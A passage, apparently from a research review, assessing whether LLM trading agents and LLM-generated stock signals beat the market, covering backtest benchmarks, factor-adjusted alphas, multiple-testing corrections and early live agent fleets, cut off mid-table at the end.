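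The instructions explain the task without recommending a trading style, and the LLM has to give a short reason for each order. The program skips orders for stocks that don't exist and fills the rest at the next morning's opening price, plus costs. If the LLM gives no usable reply, which happened at only 4 of 4,394 steps, the agent keeps its portfolio unchanged.

Suppose an agent with $100,000 decides on Monday evening to put 10% into a stock that closed at $200. The stock opens on Tuesday at $202, a 1% overnight gap. The benchmark charges 5 bp plus a tenth of that gap, or 15 bp in total, and market impact is negligible for such a small order. The agent therefore pays about $202.30 a share, gets about 49 shares and misses the overnight rise, as a real trader would have.

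Many published agents are more elaborate. FinMem stores past events in a layered memory, FinAgent can use tools and read price charts, and TradingAgents divides the work among LLMs that act as analysts, traders and risk managers.

### Early claims and a longer test

*FinMem* (2023) reported better trading results than rival agents on five companies, including Tesla and Netflix. Tests of this kind were short. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, list six months and five stocks for FinMem, and three months and three stocks for TradingAgents. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who compared agents before and after their training cutoff.)

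Reruns of FinMem on Tesla for October 2022 to April 2023, when the stock fell 20%, earned 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o, compared with 62% in the original test. OpenAI had not yet released either model when FinMem came out, so the change of model may explain part of the gap. On Microsoft, holding the stock earned 21%, more than the rerun with either model.

Their own framework, FINSABER, extended the test to 2004–2024. For each window, the researchers chose from the stocks then in the S&P 500, including companies that later left the market. Every strategy traded each stock separately, and the researchers averaged the results after deducting brokers' commissions. The agents used models of the GPT-4o generation. The conventional forecasters were XGBoost and ARIMA, an older statistical method that predicts a series from its own recent values and errors.

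| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, five random stocks | Annual return | Sharpe ratio, stocks with momentum | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 6.9% | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| XGBoost | −0.06 | 3.1% | 0.09 | 6.1% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 14.0% |
| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 0.03 | 3.6% |

Neither agent had a significant alpha. FinAgent came closest, with an alpha of 6.6% on the momentum stocks, but the p-value was 0.35, so this could easily be luck. GPT-4o's training data probably covered most of these years, which should have helped the agents, so their poor results are more convincing than good ones would have been.

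Conventional machine learning did worse in the table than Li and colleagues' conclusions suggest, since XGBoost had a lower Sharpe ratio than FinAgent in both columns. But FINSABER used XGBoost to time trades in one stock at a time and didn't test it on ranking hundreds of stocks against each other, which is its strength.

Li and colleagues also argue that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. In years when the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, FinAgent's average Sharpe ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for buying and holding. In years when the index lost at least 20%, FinAgent averaged −0.38 and buying and holding averaged −0.28. The claim about falling markets is less well supported, because only 2008 clearly qualifies as a falling year under that definition.

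### Where the returns came from

Wang tested six small and mid-size models in three market periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the bear market of 2022, and the rally from January to 11 November 2026. The table shows average returns after costs in the runs that hid names and dates.

| Trader | Training cutoff | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Feb 2026 | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
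| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Jul 2025 | +16.9% | −5.3% | +7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Jan 2026 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Jun 2026 | +7.4% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Dec 2023 | +10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| Trend following | – | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |
| SPY | – | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |

All six models lost less than SPY in 2022, but they had on average only 44% of their money in stocks that year. Their timing in 2020 was poor. They held 69% in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

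The trend-following rule buys a stock when its short-term average price rises above its longer-term average. It beat every agent in 2020 and 2026, though five of the six models beat it in 2022. The comparison is fair in that the rule had the same 56 stocks and costs, but a rule that holds winners for months benefits more than most from a list of companies that were still large in 2026. Wang gives no alpha for the rule, so its lead may also come from factor exposure. Simple software could therefore earn more than these agents, but the result doesn't show that the software had an edge.

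None of the 91 runs, including those with real names, produced a significant alpha. The largest absolute t-statistic was 1.79, and factor exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run.

A single one-year run was unlikely to show a significant alpha, even for a skilled agent. With a standard error of 7.2 points, an agent with a true alpha of 5% a year, which would be excellent, has only about an 11% chance of reaching significance. The average alpha over all runs is more informative, at −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. This makes a useful average edge unlikely for these agents in these three markets, but one good model could still be hidden among several poor ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had alphas of 3.6%, −0.5% and 1.8% in the three periods, each from one run, which is consistent with either a real edge or none.

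Wang's comparison has no trained forecasting model. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied the FAA headline) compares ten frontier language models of early 2026 with 18 conventional models that the researchers trained on data up to 2022. Its benchmark, KTD-Fin, uses stocks in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, and the test ran from January 2024 to April 2026. The benchmark gave the language models six tools for looking up prices, trading volumes and indicators, but hid names and dates and provided no news. It charged 5 bp for purchases and 15 bp for sales.

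The index returned 36.9%. Five of the ten LLM agents and 14 of the 18 conventional models beat it. The median Sharpe ratio was about 0.7 for the agents and 1.4 for the conventional models. Twelve of the conventional models had a higher ratio than the best agent. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest return of any agent, at 85.3%, close to the 86.6% of the best conventional model. But its Sharpe ratio was 1.13, compared with 2.02 for that model.

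Zhu and colleagues then split each agent's daily return into three parts:

return = common market return + Σ (style exposure × style return) + selection alpha

The nine styles include momentum, volatility and how easily a stock trades. Selection alpha is the remaining return, and it measures whether the agent picked better stocks than others with the same style. The table shows six of the ten agents. The three parts are averages over repeated runs and the total return is a median, so the rows don't add up exactly.

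| Agent | Total return | Market | Style | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0% | +16.6% | +0.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8% | +29.2% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0% | +11.8% | −14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3% | +23.6% | −38.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +1.4% | +38.5% | +23.1% | −43.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1% | +22.0% | −77.8% |

All the agents gained from the market and from their investment styles, but all except Claude Opus 4.7 lost from their choice of stocks. The four agents with the worst stock selection also traded the most. Their purchases and sales totaled 73 to 101 times their capital each year, which would cost roughly 7% to 10% of that capital at the benchmark's rates.

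This is the best direct comparison between frontier agents and traditional machine learning, and the conventional models earned clearly better risk-adjusted returns. They did so without being retrained during the test, which *QuantBench* found to be the worst of several retraining schedules. But the researchers did not publish the same three-way split for the conventional models. Those models used only the nine style measures as inputs, so much of their profit may also have been style return. The test therefore shows that they chose better exposures than the agents did, but it is unknown whether they had any selection alpha.

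### How a shared taste can look like skill

Even a statistically significant alpha can come from exposure to a factor that the regression omits. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) describes a test in which Steven Edwards gave GPT-4o 100 investor personas, such as value investors, momentum traders and contrarians, and asked each to name 50 US stocks. The 50 most frequently named stocks, weighted by company size, returned 29.5% a year over 561 trading days, compared with 15.3% for SPY. The test period began in January 2024, after the model's October 2023 cutoff. After adjusting for the market, size, value, profitability, investment and momentum, the alpha was about 10% a year, with a t-statistic of 3.27.

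The personas' combined list matched 92% of the list that GPT-4o gave when asked once with a neutral prompt, which suggests that the personas brought little different knowledge to the task. Just 25 personas were enough to reproduce about 88% of the combined list. All 50 companies belonged to the S&P 500. Edwards concludes that the personas mostly named the companies that get the most media coverage, many of which were large technology firms during a boom in AI stocks.

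The standard factors don't fully capture such a boom. Suppose large technology companies return 20 percentage points a year more than the six factors predict, and an investor holds half of a portfolio in them. The regression will show an alpha of 10% a year even if the investor knows nothing about any individual company. The t-statistic will be high if the boom was steady, because it measures how consistently the portfolio beat the prediction, whatever the cause.

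Wang's regression includes the Nasdaq 100's return relative to SPY, which would account for much of the effect of a technology tilt. It would be easy to run the same regression on Edwards's portfolio, and also useful to compare the portfolio with a fund that holds the largest technology companies. Edwards acknowledges that the training text might contain real information about future returns, but one market cycle is too little evidence to tell. The neutral prompt produced a nearly identical list, which makes it less likely that the personas contributed anything.

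### Individual picks and repeated runs

Testing trades separately uses far more of the evidence than testing annual returns, because a year gives only one return but hundreds of trades. Wang's agents made 9,101 purchases and sales. Each purchase was scored by the stock's return minus SPY's over the next five trading days, and each sale by the loss it avoided. The average score was −0.10%, with an interval from −0.30% to 0.09%, and half of the trades scored above zero.

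Wang then replaced the stock in every trade with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and the direction, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent without skill should average the 50th percentile of these random versions, and the agents averaged the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th. Chance alone would produce four or five in each group. Replacing the stocks in whole portfolios gave a mean percentile of 48.

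These comparisons remove the effect of holding cash and most of the effect of favouring a sector, so they are stronger evidence against stock-picking skill than the insignificant alphas. Wang also reports that the agents sold too early, since the stocks they sold beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five days (t-statistic 2.2). That finding is less secure, because the stocks on the list tended to beat SPY anyway. After 20 days, the stocks the agents had bought were ahead of SPY by 1.01%, almost the same as the 0.94% for those they had sold.

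Repeated runs also show that a leaderboard is weak evidence of which model trades better. When two runs differed only in the random seed, their returns differed by 5.2 points on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. That average gap implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points between runs of the same model, so distinguishing two models whose true averages differ by 4 points would take about ten runs of each. Extra runs average out the randomness in the LLM's answers, but they all cover the same year, so they can't show whether the better model would also do better in a different market.

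### Changing one input at a time

The most controlled experiments keep the agent and the market fixed and change one input. Wang removed the headlines given to GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, or replaced each stock's headlines with another company's, and compared each run with the same run using the original headlines.

| Change to the news | Difference in total return (18 pairs) | 95% interval |
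|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 points | −3.4 to +2.7 |
| Another company's headlines | −2.2 points | −5.3 to +1.1 |

The headlines made no measurable difference to returns, although both intervals include a possible benefit of 2 or 3 points. The agents still gave news as the reason for 29% of their normal trades, and all five models that traded regularly favored stocks with high news scores. But those scores had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the next five days' returns. The agents traded at the next open, and the timing tests showed that prices had usually absorbed the news by then.

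The headlines may have slightly reduced risk. The worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without them (interval 0.2 to 1.5). But replacing them with another company's headlines did not clearly increase that loss, so the benefit may not have come from the news about each stock. When a company in the portfolio had bad news, the agents sold its stock 31.4% of the time with the headlines and 31.2% without them.

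Across 43 pairs of runs, showing the agents real names and dates raised their market exposure by 0.21 on average and their return by 1.3 points. It did not produce more significant alphas, even though Luna could recall many of the price moves of 2022.

Chen and Wang changed only the reasoning effort. Three models scored the same 100 large US stocks on 241 days in 2024, using price data, news with company names, or news with the names hidden. A fixed program bought the ten highest-scoring stocks and shorted the ten lowest, held each set for five days, and deducted 10 basis points (bp) per purchase or sale. The table shows how many bp low reasoning effort added to the daily return compared with the least reasoning available, with 95% intervals.

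| Model | Prices | Named news | Masked news |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | +6.2 (−7.2 to 19.6) | +0.4 (−9.0 to 9.8) | +1.4 (−6.8 to 9.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +3.5 (−2.5 to 9.6) | −0.6 (−5.9 to 4.7) | 0.0 (−4.3 to 4.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.8 (−6.2 to 7.7) | −0.1 (−8.1 to 7.8) | −1.1 (−8.4 to 6.2) |

All nine comparisons are inconclusive, so they don't rule out an effect from reasoning. For an 80% chance of detection, the true effect would have to be at least 6.2 to 19.2 bp a day, depending on the comparison, or roughly 16% to 48% of capital a year. The experiment would probably miss a gain of 2 bp a day, which would be worth about 5% a year.

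Luna also did little extra reasoning. Its reported total works out to about 90 reasoning tokens per batch of 25 stocks, whereas DeepSeek-Flash used about 22,000 across its three reasoning levels. The models also showed little skill for reasoning to improve. Of the 18 portfolios in the main comparison, 13 lost money after costs, and the best earned 2.2% a year.

One result did point to harm. Chen and Wang had each model score the stocks three times on 48 of the dates. For DeepSeek-Flash with masked news, low reasoning reduced the return in all three repeats, by 9.0 bp a day on average (interval −16.2 to −1.8), so the reduction didn't depend on one unlucky set of answers. It may be specific to those 48 dates, though, because the estimate for the same comparison over the full year was slightly positive. Luna's results with masked news were less stable and changed sign between repeats (+5.8,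 −6.7 and −2.4 bp).

Instructions about risk had the clearest effect. In a smaller test with nine stocks and index funds, Wang told Luna to keep at least 30% in cash whenever the prompt labelled the market "uncertain" or "risk-off". The share of the account in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30 percentage points. The largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. A rule to keep half the account in cash at all times raised the return by 24 points in 2022 and lowered it by 25 points in 2020. None of the rules measurably improved the choice of stocks.

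Wang concludes that builders should supply the edge themselves and use the agent to carry out their plan. The agent must follow instructions reliably for this to work, but a few lines of ordinary code can enforce a cash limit every time, so reliability isn't a reason to prefer an LLM. An LLM would be more useful for rules that need interpretation, such as selling if management appears to be hiding a problem. These experiments didn't test such rules.

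### The case for better agents

Most of these agents had little chance to use what LLMs do best. KTD-Fin gave its agents no text. Wang's agents saw a few headlines about 56 of the world's most closely followed companies, and had no tools or long-term memory. FINSABER used only public data, leaving out private news feeds and analysts' reports. A human analyst under the same limits would probably have struggled too. An agent that spent a day reading a small company's filings, customer reviews and court records might find something that prices don't yet reflect. Wang accepts that an agent with private data or a tested signal is "a different system".

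The first tests of late-2026 models show no edge yet, although models have improved quickly. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built forecasting models on disguised data, submitted predictions in regular rounds and staked money on them. None beat the platform's benchmark. With the same prompts, agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 returned 20.2% on average, compared with 11.1% for Kimi K3 and 2.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

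Part of that gap came from missed submissions and stakes rather than from forecasting. Half of the 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents never staked anything, and some stopped permanently while still building their models. If they had submitted in every round and staked fully, they would have returned 7.3%. Better software around the LLM could prevent such failures. In a separate test, using a more expensive model didn't help. Claude Fable 5.1 cost about ten times as much per agent as Opus 5.5 but returned 7.3%, compared with 10.1% for Opus, a difference that could be due to chance.

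*AStockArena* (2026) ran GPT-6 Sol on historical Chinese market data. The model executed its 96 trades without error, but an audit found gaps in the evidence for 41 of them. Replaying the account with one of the audit's filters raised the cumulative return by 33 points. This suggests that agents might improve if software checked each reason before placing the order. But the model's training data may have covered the period, so the returns are weak evidence of trading skill.

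Judging probabilities well doesn't guarantee a profit either. *ForecastGym* (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, forecast the answers to questions without seeing the market price, then bet wherever their forecasts differed from that price. Holding every bet until the question was settled lost 4 to 6 cents per dollar on average. The uncertainty intervals ran from losses of more than 20 cents to gains of nearly 20 cents or more, so the true result could be a profit.

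The best argument for agents is therefore about research that no published experiment has yet measured well. That research would still have to add an edge over what a traditional model could earn from the same data. For example, a firm that buys card-spending figures could also put them into a ridge regression, which might earn most of the same profit.

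## Experiments in which language models design the signals

Researchers have tested LLMs more on designing signals than on any other research task. The LLM writes formulas and a small conventional model trades on them, so the LLM's response time doesn't matter. Results are also repeatable, because a formula gives the same answer every time, whereas repeated runs of a trading agent differ. For this reason, *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has LLMs write signal code rather than place orders.

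### One formula through the loop

The LLM proposes a formula and revises it after seeing its backtest score. In an invented example, the LLM starts from the idea that stocks tend to rebound after a sharp fall, and proposes

score = −(return over the last 5 days) ÷ (typical daily move)

The backtest gives a RankIC of 0.020 but a Sharpe ratio of only 0.1 after costs. The heaviest losses came from stocks that had fallen on unusually heavy trading. The LLM's proposed explanation is that heavy trading often reflects real news, so those falls are less likely to reverse. The LLM's second formula divides the score by the ratio of recent to normal trading volume.

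| Stock | 5-day return | Typical daily move | First score | Volume relative to normal | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6% | 2% | 3.0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| B | −6% | 4% | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | +3% | 1% | −3.0 | 1 | −3.0 |

Stock B now ranks above stock A. The LLM also averages the scores over ten days to reduce turnover. The new version has a RankIC of 0.026 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 after costs. The program checks that the formula isn't a near copy of a signal the firm already uses, then adds the scores as a new column in the table used to train a boosted-tree model to forecast returns.

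Because the loop selects signals by their backtest score, it will favor signals that benefit from any flaw in the backtest. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHAQT-BENCH*, warn that code written by an LLM can accidentally use future data, which inflates the score. *GoAnt* (2026) points out that earlier search systems leave trading costs out of the score, so signals that change too fast to trade are not penalized.

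An LLM can't replace the backtest with its own judgement. *AlphaBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tested LLMs on generating formulas, judging them and searching for better ones. According to *AgonAlpha* (2026), the LLMs' judgements were close to random. *AlphaBench* itself found strong potential but persistent problems with robustness, search efficiency and practical use.

### New features for a boosted-tree model

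In *Generative AI for Stock Selection*, Rasekhschaffe (2026) had GPT-4.1 write features from three datasets covering the 2,500 largest US stocks. LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, then forecast returns from those features. The baseline was LightGBM using the data vendors' original columns. GPT-4.1 proposed and refined the features on data from 2015 to 2018, and the main test ran from 2019 to 2024, with a one-day delay before each trade. The table shows Sharpe ratios before trading costs.

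| Data | Vendor's columns | LLM features | Both in one model | Average of the models' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' forecasts | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.27 | 1.14 |
| Options | 1.33 | 0.95 or 1.46 | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| Prices and volumes | 0.87 | 1.07 | – | 1.17 |

The two figures for options are 0.95 with hand-written prompts and 1.46 with prompts optimised by a program. Rasekhschaffe reports an improvement of 14% to 91%, depending on the data and set-up. In the table, adding LLM features to the baseline raised the Sharpe ratio by 8% to 66%, and the hand-written prompts for options did worse than the baseline.

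The study's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much alpha the LLM strategy adds to the conventional one, although the study doesn't regress the first on the second. The correlation between the two was 0.06 for analysts' forecasts and 0.14 for prices. If those correlations hold for returns, the added alpha has an information ratio of about 0.9 in each case, which over six years of data gives a t-statistic of about 2.3. For options, the t-statistic would be 1.9 or 3.4, depending on the prompts. These estimates are before costs, but they are some of the better evidence that an LLM can add to a conventional model.

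Trading costs remove much of this performance. Rasekhschaffe estimated the cost of each position for a $100 million fund that combined all the models. With daily trading, costs reduced the Sharpe ratio from 2.27 to −1.24. Averaging the forecasts over 21 days cut turnover by 82%, and costs then reduced the ratio from 1.57 to 0.78. That test covers 2,301 trading days, about nine years, so it must include some of the years the LLM used to develop its features. The study gives no matching figure for the baseline alone, so the LLM's contribution after realistic costs is unknown.

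The baseline was also weak because it used raw columns. Most of the LLM's features rank stocks against each other, scale by volatility, or compare short and long periods. These are standard steps that a researcher could apply to the same columns without an LLM. The test shows that engineered features beat raw columns, but not that the LLM engineers them better than a person or a cheaper program would.

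The LLM's features performed much better with accurate documentation. Before each request, the system looked up descriptions of the data and added them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The features had a Sharpe ratio of −0.11 when the documentation of the analyst data was corrupted, and 0.97 after Rasekhschaffe corrected it. An LLM that is given the wrong description of a column can write code that runs without errors but ranks stocks by the wrong quantity. Rasekhschaffe reports a p-value below 0.001 for this effect, which looks too low, because a gap of 1.07 between two nearly uncorrelated strategies over six years is only about two standard errors.

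### Comparisons with older automated search

Programs searched for formulas long before LLMs existed. Genetic programming mutates and recombines formulas and keeps the best ones. In reinforcement learning, a neural network builds a formula one symbol at a time and learns from the finished formula's score. Neither method uses the meaning of a data column, so both can waste computation on formulas that make no economic sense.

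Developers of LLM systems usually report that their systems outperform the alternatives. In *Navigating the Alpha Jungle*, Shi, Duan and Li combined an LLM with tree search and reported better predictions and trading results than existing methods.

That advantage did not appear when outsiders ran the systems under the same rules. *FactorBench* (Wang and Ventre, 2026) compared nine search methods on large companies in the US, Hong Kong, mainland China, the UK and Japan. All three LLM systems used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The methods searched data from 2017 to 2021, and data from 2022 and 2023 were used to choose among the results. A ridge regression then combined each method's signals into one portfolio for 2024 and 2025. The benchmark charged 10 basis points per dollar traded plus the cost of borrowing shares. Alpha101, a published list of formulas, served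 as a reference.

The table shows averages over the five markets for six of the nine methods. The second IC excludes the effects of market exposure, volatility, momentum, short-term reversal and liquidity.

| Source of signals | Hours per run | IC | IC after controls | Long–short Sharpe ratio after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha101 (published formulas) | – | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.32 |
| Genetic programming | 0.1 | 0.017 | −0.007 | 0.34 |
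| AlphaQCM (reinforcement learning) | 8.2 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.67 |
| AlphaSAGE (generative network) | 0.3 | 0.011 | −0.003 | 0.39 |
| R&D-Agent (LLM) | 10.8 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.68 |
| QuantaAlpha (LLM) | 27.9 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.32 |
| AlphaAgent (LLM) | 5.1 | 0.003 | −0.003 | −0.09 |

R&D-Agent had the highest Sharpe ratio, but nearly all of its predictive power came from familiar exposures. AlphaQCM had a Sharpe ratio almost as high and kept most of its information coefficient after controlling for those exposures. The three LLM systems averaged a Sharpe ratio of 0.31, compared with 0.34 for genetic programming and 0.38 for the three reinforcement-learning methods. With two years of returns in five markets, each figure has a standard error of at least 0.3, so the differences could easily be due to luck. Wang and Ventre conclude that no type of search consistently performs best.

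The older methods' formulas often scored much higher than the LLMs' in the search period, then lost most of that lead in later years. The LLM systems' search-period scores were less inflated because they tried fewer candidates against the search data, but their signals were no better afterwards.

*AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes Agora, a system that also searches for better ways to score formulas, on the theory that any fixed score will misjudge some formulas. Nine copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed formulas and scoring rules and reviewed the results for 100 rounds. The final test used smaller Chinese companies from January to May 2026. The model's training cutoff was January 2026, so it can't have memorised most of that period.

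Agora's 30 selected formulas had a combined Sharpe ratio of 1.87, compared with 1.33 for reinforcement learning, 0.66 for a single request to the same LLM for 50 formulas, and −1.74 for genetic programming. But the test covered only 91 trading days, and the 95% interval around Agora's result ran from about −2 to 6. Only two of its seven leads were statistically significant, those over genetic programming and random search. The genetic-programming baseline was easy to beat because its 30 formulas were all versions of a single one.

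Li and colleagues ran the full system only once, so their result may depend heavily on chance. Reinforcement learning's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.33 to −3.06 when only the random seed changed.

The treatment of costs also looks wrong. When the researchers multiplied trading costs by five, the long–short Sharpe ratio rose from 1.87 to 1.92, but higher costs can't improve a real portfolio. The program probably deducts costs from the return on the lowest-ranked stocks and then subtracts that return, which turns the cost of short selling into a gain. The reported figures are therefore closer to results before costs. Most of the profit came from the short side, since Agora's top-ranked stocks did worse than the average stock.

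None of these comparisons tests a frontier model against older search methods. *AlphaAgentEvo* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a frontier model would not necessarily win, since a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically for this search beat LLM-driven evolution that used leading commercial reasoning models.

### The best of a thousand worthless signals

The risk of choosing a lucky formula grows with the number tried, and an LLM makes trying them easy. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction. It first estimates the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach by chance:

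threshold = s × [0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here s is the spread of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 1,000 trials, the term in brackets is 3.26. Over ten years, the annual Sharpe ratios of worthless signals have a spread of about 1/√10, or 0.32, so the best of the 1,000 should have a ratio of about 1.03.

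The second step measures how far the winner is above that threshold:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((Sharpe ratio − threshold) ÷ standard error)

The result is a probability, and the standard error accounts for lopsided returns and extreme days. Suppose the best of 1,000 signals has a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over ten years. If it were the only signal tested, its t-statistic of 3.8 would make it look almost certain to be real. But its deflated Sharpe ratio is only about 0.70, and it would need a Sharpe ratio of about 1.55 to raise that to 0.95.

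The threshold depends on N, the number of trials, which is hard to count. A thousand small variations on ten ideas are closer to ten independent trials than to a thousand, and with N = 10 the threshold falls to about 0.50. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore sets N to an estimate of the number of independent trials. Researchers can also undercount by forgetting the attempts they abandoned. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) guards against this by running every strategy its LLM agents compose through a single program that records it.

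Short tests make the threshold very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counted 545 trials and had only 139 test days. The resulting threshold was 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year, and none of the paper's strategies came close to it.

A sealed test period offers another protection. If researchers choose one portfolio on earlier data and test it once on data that played no part in the search, the number of formulas they tried no longer matters. Rasekhschaffe, Wang and Ventre, and the Agora team all kept such a period, but none reports a deflated Sharpe ratio. The protection is lost if researchers change the system after seeing the result, or if the LLM has memorized data from the test period. Of the three test periods, only Agora's falls almost entirely after the model's training cutoff.

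### Recalled signals and new ones

LLMs are also trained on decades of finance research, so a signal they propose may be a published one in a new form. *Can AI Do Financial Research?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility. Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time, combined accounting figures into formulas, such as one that favours companies with high gross profits and slow growth in assets. It was given the results after each of seven rounds and revised its ideas. The data covered US stocks from 1963 to 2024, excluding the smallest companies, and the tests deducted no trading costs.

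| Test | Signals that passed |
|---|---|
| Proposed by the LLM | 280 |
| Significant in the predicted direction | 159 |
| Still significant alongside the LLM's related signals | 38 |
| Of these, significant after a strict correction for 365 trials | 24 |
| Significant from 2010 onwards | 16 |
| Significant after controlling for the ten most similar published signals | 9 of 34 |
| Significant alpha against a standard five-factor model | 8 |

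The last four counts come from separate tests of those 38 signals (four signals had no stable result in the test against published ones). Most of the 38 pass the strict correction for luck among 280 trials. The main problem is that most repeat what known factors and published signals already capture, so they fail the other tests. Liu and colleagues estimate that six to nine survive the strictest tests.

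With feedback, the share of the loop's proposals that were significant rose from 44% in the first round to 78% in the sixth. For a program that listed standard accounting ratios without an LLM, the share was 34%. But the LLM's first prompt included that program's best results. The LLM also combined two themes where the program used one, and it got repeated feedback on the same data. The comparison can't separate these advantages from the LLM's own ability.

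Recall also makes the count of trials too low. Suppose a signal was published in 2013 because it had worked since 1963, and an LLM proposes a version of it in 2026. That version will almost certainly succeed when tested on data going back to 1963, because the original researchers had already discarded the signals that failed. The true N includes their attempts, and nobody knows how many there were. The results since 2010 are therefore more informative than those for the full sample, although many of the signals were published before then and the LLM's training data may include how they performed afterward.

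Wang and Ventre found the same tendency with prices and volumes. R&D-Agent's signals had a typical correlation of 0.09 with the Alpha101 formulas, about the same as those formulas have with one another, compared with 0.02 for signals from genetic programming. Agora adopted only two new scoring rules in 100 rounds, and both were already standard in the industry.

### Better signals or cheaper ones

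An LLM could help a firm by finding signals that other methods miss, or by finding ordinary signals with less work. There is little evidence for the first benefit. In the one broad comparison, LLM signals did no better than those from older search methods, and few of the signals in the accounting study were new. A handful of new signals could still be valuable, but a firm would need years of later returns to confirm them.

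Whether LLMs save work depends on what they replace. They are slower than genetic programming, which delivered 20 signals in about eight minutes in FactorBench, while the LLM-based R&D-Agent took nearly 11 hours to deliver about seven. Alpha101, a published list of signals, required no search and kept more of its IC after controls than any of the nine methods.

An LLM looks very cheap compared with human researchers. The accounting study's 280 proposals took about 56 requests. If each request used 20,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, they would cost about $45 in total at the frontier prices assumed earlier. A person might need weeks to propose and code that many formulas. However, none of these studies timed a human team on the same task, and people did most of the difficult work by building the data, the backtest and the novelty tests.

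The saving should be largest with unfamiliar data. An LLM can read a vendor's manual for 109 columns of options data, which genetic programming can't, and the experiment with corrupted documentation suggests that the LLM uses what it reads. FactorBench couldn't test this advantage because it gave every method the same familiar prices and volumes. A fairer test of LLMs would compare them with genetic programming and a human researcher on a new, well-documented data set, over a period after the model's training cutoff.

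## Live trading records and reports from investment firms

A live test records each forecast before the outcome exists, so the model can't have learned the outcome in training. Researchers can therefore test the newest frontier models, which have almost no market data from after their training cutoff for a backtest. If researchers trade real money, they also see the prices their orders get.

Timing errors can return when someone analyses the live trading record. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) examined two large fleets of agents and had to retract an apparent edge caused by a timestamp fault.

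Live records are also short, and skill takes years to detect. A strategy needs an information ratio of about 2.2 to reach a t-statistic of 2 in ten months, and about 8 to reach it in 21 days. Thousands of accounts running at once provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would, because they all trade under the same market conditions. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as independent made their confidence intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. Public records are also biased toward success, because people who lose money have little reason to publish.

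### Two fleets of trading agents

DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds trading agents, ran both fleets. In the first, from 26 February to 18 March 2026, users put real ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) into 3,505 accounts called vaults. An agent built on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, controlled each vault. About every five minutes, the agent either did nothing or traded among 12 memecoins, which are crypto tokens that usually begin as jokes and are not backed by a business.

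The median vault lost 50.8% of its deposit, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Together, however, the owners withdrew 92% of the ether they had put in. Their combined loss could be this much smaller than the median loss if the largest vaults lost little or barely traded.

Fees could explain most of the median loss. Every swap cost 2.3%, so a vault that swapped its whole balance 30 times would have lost half of it to fees alone (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50). The average vault made about 86 transactions, though many probably involved only part of the balance. A boosted-tree model that traded this often would also have lost heavily.

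The second fleet had 500 to 599 agents and traded from June to August 2026. Most of the active agents used Qwen3.7-Plus. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire, on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. Most accounts held $10,000 of paper money and traded at live prices. Only 6 of the 19 users traded with real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000. Barton and colleagues analysed paper and real trades together, so the results below mostly reflect paper trades. The results cover the four days to 15 August, except for the share of accounts in profit, which covers the last week.

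| Measure | Agents | Hyperliquid retail traders |
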